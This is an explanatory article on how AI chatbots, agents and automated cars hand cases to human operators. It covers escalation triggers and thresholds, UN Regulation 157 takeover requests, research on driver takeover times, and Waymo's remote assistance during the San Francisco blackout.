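# Escalation and handoff from AI assistants and agents to human operators

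## What happens when an AI system passes a case to a person

Companies often build AI systems that can hand part of their work back to a person. A support chatbot passes a complaint to a service agent, a symptom checker sends a patient to a doctor, a coding program stops and asks its user, and a self-driving car signals the driver to take the wheel. Escalation is the decision, made by the system or by a rule written in advance, to pass a case to a person instead of acting on it. Handoff is the whole transfer, from the event that triggers it to the moment the person is in effective charge. The operator is the person who receives the case, whatever their job title.

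The system may need many different things from the operator. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps, usually with a language model choosing the steps), lists missing information, credentials, approval for an irreversible action, a decision when two policies conflict, physical work, and someone to accept responsibility for a judgement. None of the systems and documents it covers provides a general protocol for recruiting people for this work and checking what they do.

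Two proposals address parts of this. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format that agents can use to find and message people. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a shared workspace that keeps a record of who did what. Liang and colleagues tried A2H on one simulated server fault, and Shahid and colleagues call CHAP a working draft. Both proposals are better evidence of the distinctions designers think they need than of how handoffs go in practice.

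### A disputed refund

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's chatbot that the $180 coffee machine she bought there arrived cracked. The chatbot retrieves the order and finds that the courier recorded an undamaged parcel and that the return window closed two days ago. The customer replies that she reported the damage in the first week and nobody answered. The chatbot's instructions don't cover a late claim with an unconfirmed earlier complaint, and in any case the shop doesn't let it pay out more than $50 by itself.

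The trigger is the event that starts the handoff. Here it could be the $50 limit or the customer asking for a person.

The case is then routed to an operator. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots, the chatbot sends the conversation to an "engagement hub", the software that service staff work in, and the hub looks for the best available human agent. According to Microsoft's *Configure handoff to any generic engagement hub*, the chatbot sends the context before the hub chooses, because the choice depends on both skill and availability. If a shop switches on escalation without connecting a hub, the customer gets a simple message, to which the shop can add a link to its support site. It is doubtful whether this counts as escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into programs that check conversations, counts a live transfer, a ticket that a human specialist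 will handle, or notice that a person will get in touch, but not a phone number or a general support address.

After the handoff, the customer's wait depends on who else is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that have both paused to ask the same person a question. It also cites the customer-service agents at OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, where staff can adjust the thresholds for escalation when they are short-handed, so a complaint that would reach a person on a quiet day might stay with the chatbot on a busy one.

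Context transfer is the passing of information about the case to the operator. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a fixed package: a description of the task, the work already done, stored memory and the reason for the handoff. Microsoft's version includes the full conversation and a set of labelled facts, such as the last topic ("Return items"), the customer's recent phrases, the language and an optional private note to the operator. If two topics in the conversation used similarly named facts, the most recent one takes precedence, so a later order number could replace one from the start of the chat, and the operator would have to read back through the conversation to find it. The operator may also lack information that never entered the chat, such as an earlier complaint in an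 email inbox that the chatbot did not search.

The operator now has to regain an understanding of the case, and the software helps least with this stage. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examines how Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce hand over conversations. All three supply a history or a summary, but their documentation describes no way to confirm that the person receiving it has understood it.

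Strictly, the handoff ends once the operator is in charge, but its usefulness depends on two more stages. First, the operator decides the case, here by finding the old email and allowing the refund. She then either closes the case herself or returns it to the chatbot, which issues the payment and finishes the conversation. If she closes it without noting why she overruled the courier's record, the next case of a cracked coffee machine will be escalated in the same way. Shahid and colleagues want every human correction stored with its reason, partly to prevent such repeats.

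### What sets a handoff off

The simplest trigger for a handoff is a request from the user. Microsoft's chatbots respond to a phrase such as "talk to agent" at any point in the conversation. This trigger relies on the user to notice that the chatbot is failing. A customer who reads a fluent but mistaken explanation of why her claim has lapsed may leave without asking for a person.

A fixed rule triggers a handoff when a case has a property that a designer specified in advance. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as cancelling orders and authorizing large refunds. The shop's $50 limit is a rule of this kind. Rules are useful mainly because they are easy to check and apply however confident the model is. But they miss cases their designer did not foresee. For example, the $50 limit never stops a fraudster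 who asks for $45.

Low confidence works differently because it depends on the system's own estimate of the probability that its intended action is right. The system passes the case on if that estimate falls below an escalation threshold, which *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives from how serious each kind of mistake is. Liang and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.8, in which an agent repairing a web service cannot tell which of two configuration files is live and asks an engineer to choose. This method depends on calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Shahid and colleagues allow a task to include a confidence figure, but they do not claim that figures from different models are comparable, and they leave calibration to whoever runs the system.

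A company can also use a second system to monitor the first. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. A human supervisor is responsible for each chat the AI handles, but supervisors cannot follow every chat, so a monitoring algorithm flags those where the question exceeds what the AI can do or the customer shows frustration or doubt. Supervisors may also step in unprompted. The paper calls this a human-initiated escalation, although the AI system has no part in the decision.

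Repeated failure is the last common trigger. OpenAI advises limiting retries, for instance when an agent still doesn't understand what a customer wants after several attempts, and Liang and colleagues include a trigger for agents that loop or run out of steps. This kind of trigger needs only a counter and doesn't depend on the model's ability to assess itself, but the handoff comes late, after the customer has already explained the request several times.

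A system can use several of these triggers at once. AWS lists low confidence, high stakes and exhausted retries together, and advises builders to make sure they can see when each one fires.

### Taking over, answering, approving

Some handoffs give the operator the whole case to finish, as at Taobao, where the supervisor takes over the chat and completes it. These handoffs are the most demanding for the operator, who needs to know the history, the customer's mood and the remaining options.

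In other handoffs, the operator only answers a single question, and the case stays with the system. Shahid and colleagues call such a question a whisper. Midway through a task, the agent sends a short query with set options and a deadline. In their example, a customer has two open orders and mentions cancelling only one. The operator can answer in a few seconds with very little context, but the system has chosen which context to show and which options to offer. If the shop's chatbot asks "refund or replacement?", an operator who picks one may never learn that the courier disputes the damage.

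An approver gets a proposed action and decides whether it goes ahead. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a model can decide to cancel a customer's order, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the step. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* reserves approval for high-risk or irreversible actions, lets medium-risk ones proceed with a notice to staff, and leaves the rest to the system. It recommends showing the approver the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the agent's actions so far. An approver may still approve without reading, and Shahid and colleagues list this among the things their protocol does not defend against.

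One case can involve more than one of these roles. Shahid and colleagues give an example in which an agent asks a supervisor whether to refund or replace an item, then drafts a reply offering a goodwill credit. The credit exceeds a policy limit, so a reviewer has to approve it. The reviewer changes the amount to one that exceeds a second limit, so two more people vote on it before another agent pays the money out.

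### Seconds, minutes and days

In a car, the handoff takes seconds. The car issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving. The road ahead determines the time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment the system can no longer handle the driving. The driver has no time to read a summary, so what they were doing just before the signal matters far more than any information the car can send with it.

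Researchers describe the danger as being "out of the loop", meaning that a person has not followed the task and does not know its current situation. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues proposed a definition for drivers in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (2018). According to the summary in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), a driver who steers and monitors is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the idea to developers who review code that an AI agent wrote. The position of the service agent who receives the refund dispute differs slightly because she was never in the loop and has to learn the case from the beginning.

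An operator who takes over a live chat has a few minutes to understand the case. The customer is present and can repeat whatever was lost in the transfer, so a poor handoff can be repaired as long as the customer stays patient.

Other handoffs take days. Microsoft's *Topic escalation analysis* gives tickets and scheduled callbacks as the alternative to a live transfer. Liang and colleagues propose that an agent expecting a slow answer save its state, suspend itself and resume when the reply arrives. If it needs permission urgently, it should keep the session open and wait, which uses more computing resources. A ticket gives the operator time to look for an old email, but the agent's saved state can become outdated in the meantime. If the agent suspends itself on Monday and resumes on Thursday with permission to send a replacement coffee machine, the machine may have sold out, or the customer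 may have disputed the charge with her bank.

Every handoff needs a default action, decided in advance, which the system takes if no person answers in time. AWS advises setting a timeout, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe action. It warns that without a timeout an agent can stall indefinitely. A whisper includes its own default, which applies if the deadline passes. Shahid and colleagues also require the record to show whether a person deliberately declined to decide or simply didn't answer, since the two look much the same if the record shows only that no decision was made.

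The "safe" option is not always obvious. In the refund case, paying costs the shop $180, refusing wrongs the customer if her account is true, and leaving the case open repeats the treatment she complained about. Engineers who rely on a person as a safeguard also have to estimate how often that safeguard will fail when the system escalates a case.

### Missed and needless escalation

A system that can escalate can make two kinds of mistake about it. A missed escalation is a case the system kept that should have gone to a person. A needless escalation is a case it passed on and would have handled correctly. Here are invented figures for 1,000 refund requests, in a shop whose chatbot escalates when its confidence is below 0.70:

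| | Chatbot would get it wrong | Chatbot would get it right |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to a person | 150 | 100 (needless) |
| Kept by the chatbot | 50 (missed) | 700 |

The manager dislikes the 50 customers with wrong answers and raises the threshold to 0.85. More of the difficult cases now reach a person, and so do many easy ones in which the chatbot was right but only moderately confident:

| | Chatbot would get it wrong | Chatbot would get it right |
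|---|---|---|
| Passed to a person | 180 | 260 (needless) |
| Kept by the chatbot | 20 (missed) | 540 |

Missed escalations fall by 30, needless ones rise by 160, and the staff's workload goes from 250 cases to 440. With these figures, the higher threshold is an improvement only if one missed escalation does more harm than about five needless ones (160 divided by 30). That is plausible for a $180 refund and less so for a question about opening hours. In medicine or driving, a missed escalation could do vastly more harm than a needless one.

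The trade-off exists because some wrong answers have high confidence estimates and some right ones have low estimates. Any threshold therefore lets some wrong answers through and sends some right ones to a person. Moving the threshold alone reduces one of these errors but increases the other. A model whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones could reduce both at once, and so could a well-chosen rule.

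AWS warns that too many routine cases tire the people who receive them and create bottlenecks. A tired reviewer with 440 cases may catch fewer of the 180 that needed a person. The table does not show this effect because it assumes that operators handle every case they receive correctly. Companies also often face commercial pressure to escalate less. Microsoft describes fewer escalations as the ideal for its chatbots, but a lower count can mean either that the shop avoided needless escalations or that it missed necessary ones.

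Filling in such a table for a real system is harder than inventing one. Once an operator takes a case, nobody sees what the chatbot would have done with it, so someone has to reconstruct the right-hand entry in the top row. Evaluators also have to decide what "should have gone to a person" means. *SCOPE* judges from the whole conversation whether escalation was warranted, then checks separately whether the chatbot's last reply escalated. If a shop promises a person to anyone who asks, its policy requires escalation when a customer asks, even if the chatbot had the correct answer and the escalation was needless by the measure of accuracy.

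### Five questions for every case

Refund disputes, cars and medical advice have little in common in their technology, but the same five questions apply to each of them.

1. What triggers the handoff? A trigger that depends on the model's confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong, and one that depends on the user fails when the user does not know to ask.
2. How long does it take? The relevant span runs from the trigger until the operator is in effective charge, so it includes the queue and the time spent reading.
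3. What information is lost? Some disappears in the transfer, and some the system never had.
4. Is the person ready? An operator needs attention to spare, the skill and authority to decide, and some grasp of the case at the moment it arrives.
5. What happens if nobody answers? The default action may be a stop, a refusal, a second operator or an indefinite wait, and it applies exactly when the people on whom the design relies are absent.

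## The takeover request in Level 3 cars

Drivers get less time to take over from an AI system than people do in most other handoffs. Researchers have timed these takeovers in more than a hundred experiments, so there is unusually good data on how quickly people can take control of something they had stopped watching.

Car makers and regulators grade driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. In a Level 2 car, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Level 3 is the only one of these levels that relies on a driver who is allowed to look away. The car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may even watch a film, but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. A Level 4 car needs no supervision within its conditions, though the company operating it may keep remote staff to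 advise it.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for these cars and sets the conditions for approving what it calls automated lane keeping systems. According to United Nations treaty records, it took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h, and the version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The car may drive itself only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available before switching the system on.

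Suppose a driver has switched on the system in a traffic jam and is reading email on the car's central screen when the car detects roadworks ahead. The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand". For unplanned events such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load that falls off a truck, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The rule is stricter for a planned event, such as the exit from the motorway. The car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing.

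The request starts with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The car must also shut off any activity unrelated to driving on its own screens, such as email, but the rule doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand. The car keeps driving during the request. It is allowed to slow down, but generally not to stop unless the situation requires it.

The warning must become more insistent within four seconds, with a vibration if the car is moving, and it must stay that way until the request ends. In the regulation, "escalated" means only that the warning is stronger.

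The driver can end the request by holding the wheel and either switching the system off or steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the system may switch off once it confirms that the driver is attentive, meaning that their eyes are on the road or mirrors, or their head is moving mainly towards the driving task. In each case, the driver then does all the driving. The car must not switch to a lower level of continuous assistance, although it may gradually withdraw some steering support, and emergency braking stays on.

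If the driver does nothing, the car's default action is a minimum risk manoeuvre, which it may not begin until ten seconds after the request started. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². This is firm braking, but the regulation treats braking as an emergency manoeuvre only above 5 m/s². A car that can change lanes by itself may move to a safer stopping place, such as the hard shoulder, while other cars stop in their own lane. Only cars that can change lanes by themselves may use the system above 60 km/h. The driver can still take over at any point during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and stays off until the driver next starts the car.

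At 60 km/h a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h the figures are 361 and 163 metres, so a car that holds its speed during the request needs more than half a kilometre of road that it can still handle. The car can give the driver ten seconds only if it can keep driving safely for that long. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, and after a severe failure it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once.

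The regulation also covers drivers who may be unavailable to respond. A request must start if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. While the driver stays seated and belted, the system monitors signs such as blinking, eye closure, deliberate movement and use of the controls. At least two of these must have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise, the car gives a distinctive warning, followed within 15 seconds by a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep just after the last positive sign could therefore travel for 45 seconds before the request, and for at least ten more before the car begins to stop. This delay is tolerable because the car can drive without help for most of that time, and can stop if it becomes unable to do so.

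### Why Mercedes and BMW stopped offering it

Mercedes-Benz was the first maker to meet the international requirements for Level 3, in December 2021, and began offering its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Drive Pilot worked at up to 60 km/h at first, and later at up to 95 km/h. The American version followed in 2023 and worked only in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, on certain stretches of highway in California and Nevada. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the subscription cost $2,500 a year, on top of the hardware.

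In 2026 Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the new versions of the S-Class and the EQS, the two models that had offered it in America. BMW also dropped its Level 3 system from the new 7 Series, after offering it for about two years. Padeanu reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (23 November 2026) that BMW still wasn't offering it on that car but was continuing development. Stellantis declared a Level 3 system ready in February 2025 but never brought it to market, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a round-up on the Chinese technology site 快科技.

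As of late 2026, the two makers that first sold Level 3 in Europe no longer offer it on the current versions of those cars. Other Level 3 cars may still be on sale, since the reports of these withdrawals concern Europe and the United States and do not survey Chinese or Japanese makers.

The makers' reasons for dropping Level 3 are mostly commercial. BMW's option cost €5,110 in Germany and didn't work above 60 km/h, in rain, below 3°C or in construction zones. In BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026), the company says demand was too low to make a profit. The system was also expensive to build. auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* lists additional sensors, a more powerful computer and extensive testing, which matters more when the maker is responsible for the driving. Mercedes also had a technical problem. Its older computers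 lacked the processing power for speeds above 95 km/h, as auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* explains, so the company couldn't widen the system's use much further without new hardware.

Reports conflict on whether Mercedes will return to Level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company will skip to Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz draws on the same interview with Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, but also considers other company statements, including plans for a Level 3 system that works up to 130 km/h. It concludes that Mercedes hasn't given up on Level 3. Auto.cz's reading looks safer, though those plans have no date.

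For now both companies are promoting Level 2 systems, which have their own international rules in UN Regulation 171. BMW's costs €1,450. These systems work in more places than Level 3 systems, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. The maker no longer has to ensure that a driver who was allowed to look away can take over safely. Instead, it relies on the driver to keep paying attention even though the car rarely needs help.

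### Measuring the takeover

Takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 mean or median takeover times. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. In a typical study, the participant sits with hands off the wheel, often busy with a game or a text, until an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears.

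The mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Differences between the tasks explain much of that range. In one experiment, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. The longest mean time comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

To find out what slows drivers down, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, where little else differed. They then fitted a statistical model to all 520 times. The model's reference case is an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible alarm, in which the driver is looking at a fixed screen and has no other traffic to consider. It puts the average time for this case at 2.15 seconds. Here are the main effects, with plus signs for slower takeovers:

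| What changes | Pairs within the same experiment | Model, from 2.15 s |
|---|---|---|
| Driver holds a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Situation is less urgent | +1.35 s (long against short time budget) | +1.28 s (low against high urgency) |
| Alarm has sound | −1.41 s (against visual only) | −0.51 s (against no sound) |
| Alarm has vibration | −1.41 s (against visual only) | −0.35 s (added to sound) |
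| Driver has taken over once before | −1.00 s | not included |
| Other traffic matters | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Driver does a visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |

The two columns differ partly because they show different comparisons, and partly because effects in the model multiply. Holding a device adds about a quarter to the takeover time, which is 0.56 seconds in the urgent reference case and would be about 0.9 seconds in an unhurried one. The first column's figures for sound, vibration and traffic each come from five studies or fewer, so the model gives better estimates of the size of these effects.

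The finding that handheld devices slow takeovers is one of the most useful, because all the analyses agree on its direction and it has a plausible mechanism. An experiment by Zhang's group found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the alarm. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before reaching for the controls. Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible. The UN rule that blanks the car's own screens does not affect handheld devices.

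The 2.72-second average may understate how long drivers take on the road, partly because many participants had practice. Participants were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. A driver who gets a first real request months after buying the car is less prepared than a volunteer who had one twenty minutes earlier. The averages also exclude participants who never responded, which makes the results look better. Simulators may have the opposite effect, because drivers who are in no physical danger may feel less need to hurry.

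### Drivers use the time they have

Drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, the mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds, 2.05 with 4, 2.69 with 6, and 3.04 with 7.

Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation from older research on braking, in which Heikki Summala distinguished between how fast drivers can react and how fast they have reason to. A driver with three seconds grabs the wheel, while a driver with ten may first check the mirrors, shift the seat and look at what the car in the next lane is doing. The second driver scores worse on takeover time but is probably better prepared to drive.

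Part of the pattern comes from how researchers measure takeover time. If the simulated car hits the obstacle after four seconds, no driver can record a takeover time of six seconds. A short time budget therefore excludes slower responses, which lowers the average even if drivers react no faster.

This makes takeover time a poor target for designers, because a carmaker could lower it by issuing every request at the last moment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers try to give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors or warnings from other vehicles.

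### The drivers the average hides

The average of 2.72 seconds is well under the ten-second minimum, but the drivers at risk are the slowest ones, and an average is a poor guide to how long they take. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer.

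In an invented example, takeover times have a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds. They follow a lognormal distribution, which describes values that are always above zero and have a long upper tail. Half the drivers take over within about 4.3 seconds, but 19% need more than 7 seconds. About 6.3% need more than 10 seconds, the point at which a car under the UN rules could begin to stop. If the standard deviation were 1.5 seconds and the mean stayed the same, only about 0.6% would need more than 10 seconds, a difference that a report giving only the mean would not show.

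In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, conditions with slower averages also tended to have a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82, so the mean gives some information about the tail. However, the standard deviation of 1.45 that they report with the 2.72-second mean describes how much the averages differ between conditions. Individual drivers vary for further reasons, so using 1.45 in the calculation above would give a tail with no clear meaning.

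They also warn against using their data to decide what time budget is safe. Crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and experiments with a few dozen alert volunteers will almost never include one. A lognormal curve can't supply that information either, even though it extends smoothly to 60 seconds, because a sleeping driver differs from an alert one in more than speed of response.

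### How long should the car allow?

Researchers have often tested a time budget of seven seconds. One early review judged anything less too short for a fully distracted driver, and another judged ten seconds adequate. Liang, Calvert and van Lint report newer doubts about the seven-second figure, including a study in which drivers given seven seconds still understood the situation around them poorly. Recommended budgets in individual studies range from 5 to 15 seconds. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. These recommendations are hard to compare because some researchers wanted to prevent collisions and others asked what felt comfortable.

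Liang, Calvert and van Lint argue that no fixed time budget is adequate and propose an adaptive one, in which the car would predict how long the driver needs at that moment and add a buffer. When they subtracted observed takeover times from the budgets that studies had recommended, the buffer averaged 6.0 seconds, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of the recommended time is therefore for what happens after the driver's first input, such as steadying the car and changing lanes. One of the studies tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below its chosen limit.

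For the driver with the email, an adaptive car might estimate from posture and gaze that she needs four seconds, add six, and issue the request ten seconds before the roadworks. This works well for a motorway exit, whose position is known in advance, but less well for an obstacle that the sensors detect late. The distance to the obstacle then limits the time available, and the car can only extend that time by slowing down. With 200 metres left, a car has 12 seconds at 60 km/h and 18 seconds at 40 km/h.

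A car could also issue its request too early. Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose, based on the literature, that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. Outcomes improve as the budget rises past the time the driver needs, peak, and then decline because drivers find the long wait inefficient or take an early request for a false alarm. The researchers call for experiments to measure this curve. The decline depends on their counting comfort and satisfaction as outcomes, since they describe safety as staying high beyond the peak. A regulator who cared only about collisions might see a curve that rises and then flattens, and would have less reason to avoid a long budget.

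Any prediction would also have to hold outside the laboratory, and the review notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. It cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The review calculates an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the experiments. The two sets of figures may come from quite different drivers and situations, so they do not establish that ordinary owners are faster on real roads.

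### Hands on the wheel, mind elsewhere

A driver can have their hands on the wheel before knowing why the car requested a takeover. Researchers distinguish several moments in a takeover: the first glance away from the other task, the eyes reaching the road, the hands reaching the wheel, and the first real steering or braking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint note that the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore treat the first conscious input as the start of the takeover. Studies usually define this input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake past 10% of its travel.

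Even this measures only the movement of the controls. A driver who wrenches the wheel in fright also turns it by more than 2 degrees. A very short takeover time can be a sign of danger. In some of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers who had little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure a good takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint counted 38 indicators in the literature, from sideways acceleration to heart rate. A popular one is the minimum time to collision, meaning how close in time the car came to hitting something. A driver can score well on this by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for the driver and could surprise whoever is behind.

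When a driver takes over gently, the UN rules also require the car to confirm that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or that the driver's head is moving mainly towards the driving task. But a driver who holds the wheel and brakes hard enough can switch the system off without passing that check. Looking at the road also proves little about what the driver has noticed. The driver with the email might look at the roadworks and still not know that a motorcycle has been beside her rear wheel for the last minute.

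Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness. It includes noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. When the program failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. They had noticed the relevant information about as well but understood it less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of working through the problems themselves.

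Their experiment involved decisions about routes, so it doesn't show how many seconds a car maker should add. But it does suggest why an alarm is not enough. A loud enough alarm will bring the driver's eyes back to the road, but the driver also needs the understanding they would have built up gradually while driving.

Lisanne Bainbridge had described the wider problem a decade earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators must also watch the machine and step in when it fails. But people are bad at watching for long when almost nothing happens, and their manual skills fade because they rarely use them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a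 person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

A Level 3 car avoids one of these problems by letting the driver stop watching, but the driver still loses practice. As the car improves, its owner has to take over less often and so has less practice when a request comes. The one-second gain from a previous takeover is weak support for this argument, because it comes from repetition within an experiment that did not test the effect of months without practice. In the Level 2 cars that makers now prefer, drivers have to watch the road again. BMW's new system uses a camera to check whether they are paying attention, but the camera can detect only where they are looking, not whether they have followed the traffic.

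### What an office can borrow

The takeover times in the driving studies don't apply to the service agent who receives the refund dispute, because a chat, unlike a car, can wait. The time a driver takes to put down a phone and grip the steering wheel is therefore not a sound basis for a staffing target.

The difference between holding the controls and understanding the situation does carry over to AI handoffs. When a human agent clicks "accept", the software records that a person has the conversation, but she may not have read any of it. Measuring the time to that click is like measuring how quickly a driver puts their hands on the wheel, and a company could improve the figure by rewarding staff who click first and read later. The time until the agent's first reply that addresses the actual problem would be more informative, although a fast but wrong reply would still count as a success.

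Averages mislead in an office for the same reason as in a car. A mean wait of two minutes can include a few customers who waited forty, and the company needs to know how many there were and what they had asked about. The finding that people respond more slowly when they have more time is harder to apply to office work. Drivers seem to use the extra seconds to look around, but a reviewer with a Friday deadline may spend the week studying the case or may not start until Friday morning.

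Bainbridge's point about practice applies to customer service with little change. If a chatbot handles all the simple refunds, staff see only disputes, and new staff never get the easy cases their predecessors learned from. An office can address this more easily than a car maker can, by giving staff some ordinary cases to handle from start to finish.

Some software can copy the minimum risk manoeuvre. A program that has asked for permission to delete a file can usually leave the file alone until someone answers. A medical chatbot can't safely do the same, because a patient with chest pain can get worse while waiting for a nurse.

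## Waymo's remote assistants: a blackout and a school bus

A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel to respond to a takeover request. If its software is unsure what to do, the car can send a question to a person in an office, who may be in another state or country. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, calls these people remote assistance agents. Two incidents less than four weeks apart exposed different weaknesses in this arrangement. In San Francisco, so many cars requested help at once that the agents couldn't keep up. In Austin, an agent gave the wrong answer to one car's question about a school bus.

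### What a remote assistant does

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a removal van blocking its lane, and the software can't tell whether the van is about to move. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), the car's request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The agent studies the scene and replies with a fact, such as "the van has parked", or suggests a path around it. The software checks a suggested path against what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. The agent returns to the pool, and their next question may come from a car in another city.

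The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected (Waymo, 2024). The agent can also rewind the video, which helps because agents don't watch any car between requests and so start each case knowing nothing about it. Waymo measures agents' performance by correctness and handling time, so rewinding to make sure may improve an agent's correctness but worsen their handling time.

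Waymo's remote agents advise the car but do not steer it. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car handles all the real-time driving, including braking to avoid a collision, and its software keeps trying to resolve the problem while it waits for an agent. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Waymo does have a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training. Tesla gives its operators more control, letting them drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

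Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, doesn't accept that Waymo's remote assistants only give advice. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't fully operate the car. The newsletter Changing Lanes considers remote assistance old news and not very interesting. Waymo's description of the controls seems accurate, but Koopman has a point about the assistants' influence. If a car waits for a yes or no before it moves, the person who answers can determine whether it moves without touching the steering.

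### Network delay and waiting time

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

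These delays cover only the time information takes to travel between the car and the agent. The car also has to wait for an agent to become free, look at the scene and respond. In an invented example, a request waits 4 seconds for a free agent in the Philippines, who takes 8 seconds to look and reply. The network adds half a second for the round trip, for a total of 12.5 seconds. Moving the agent to Michigan would save 0.2 seconds. If all the agents were busy for three minutes, the answer would take more than three minutes to arrive, even with the same network delay.

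Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. It hasn't published the exact average or the longest waits. The slowest cases matter most, as they do with takeover times.

### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes asks a human agent to confirm first. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also admits that confirmation requests spiked, creating a backlog, and that the late answers added to congestion in some places.

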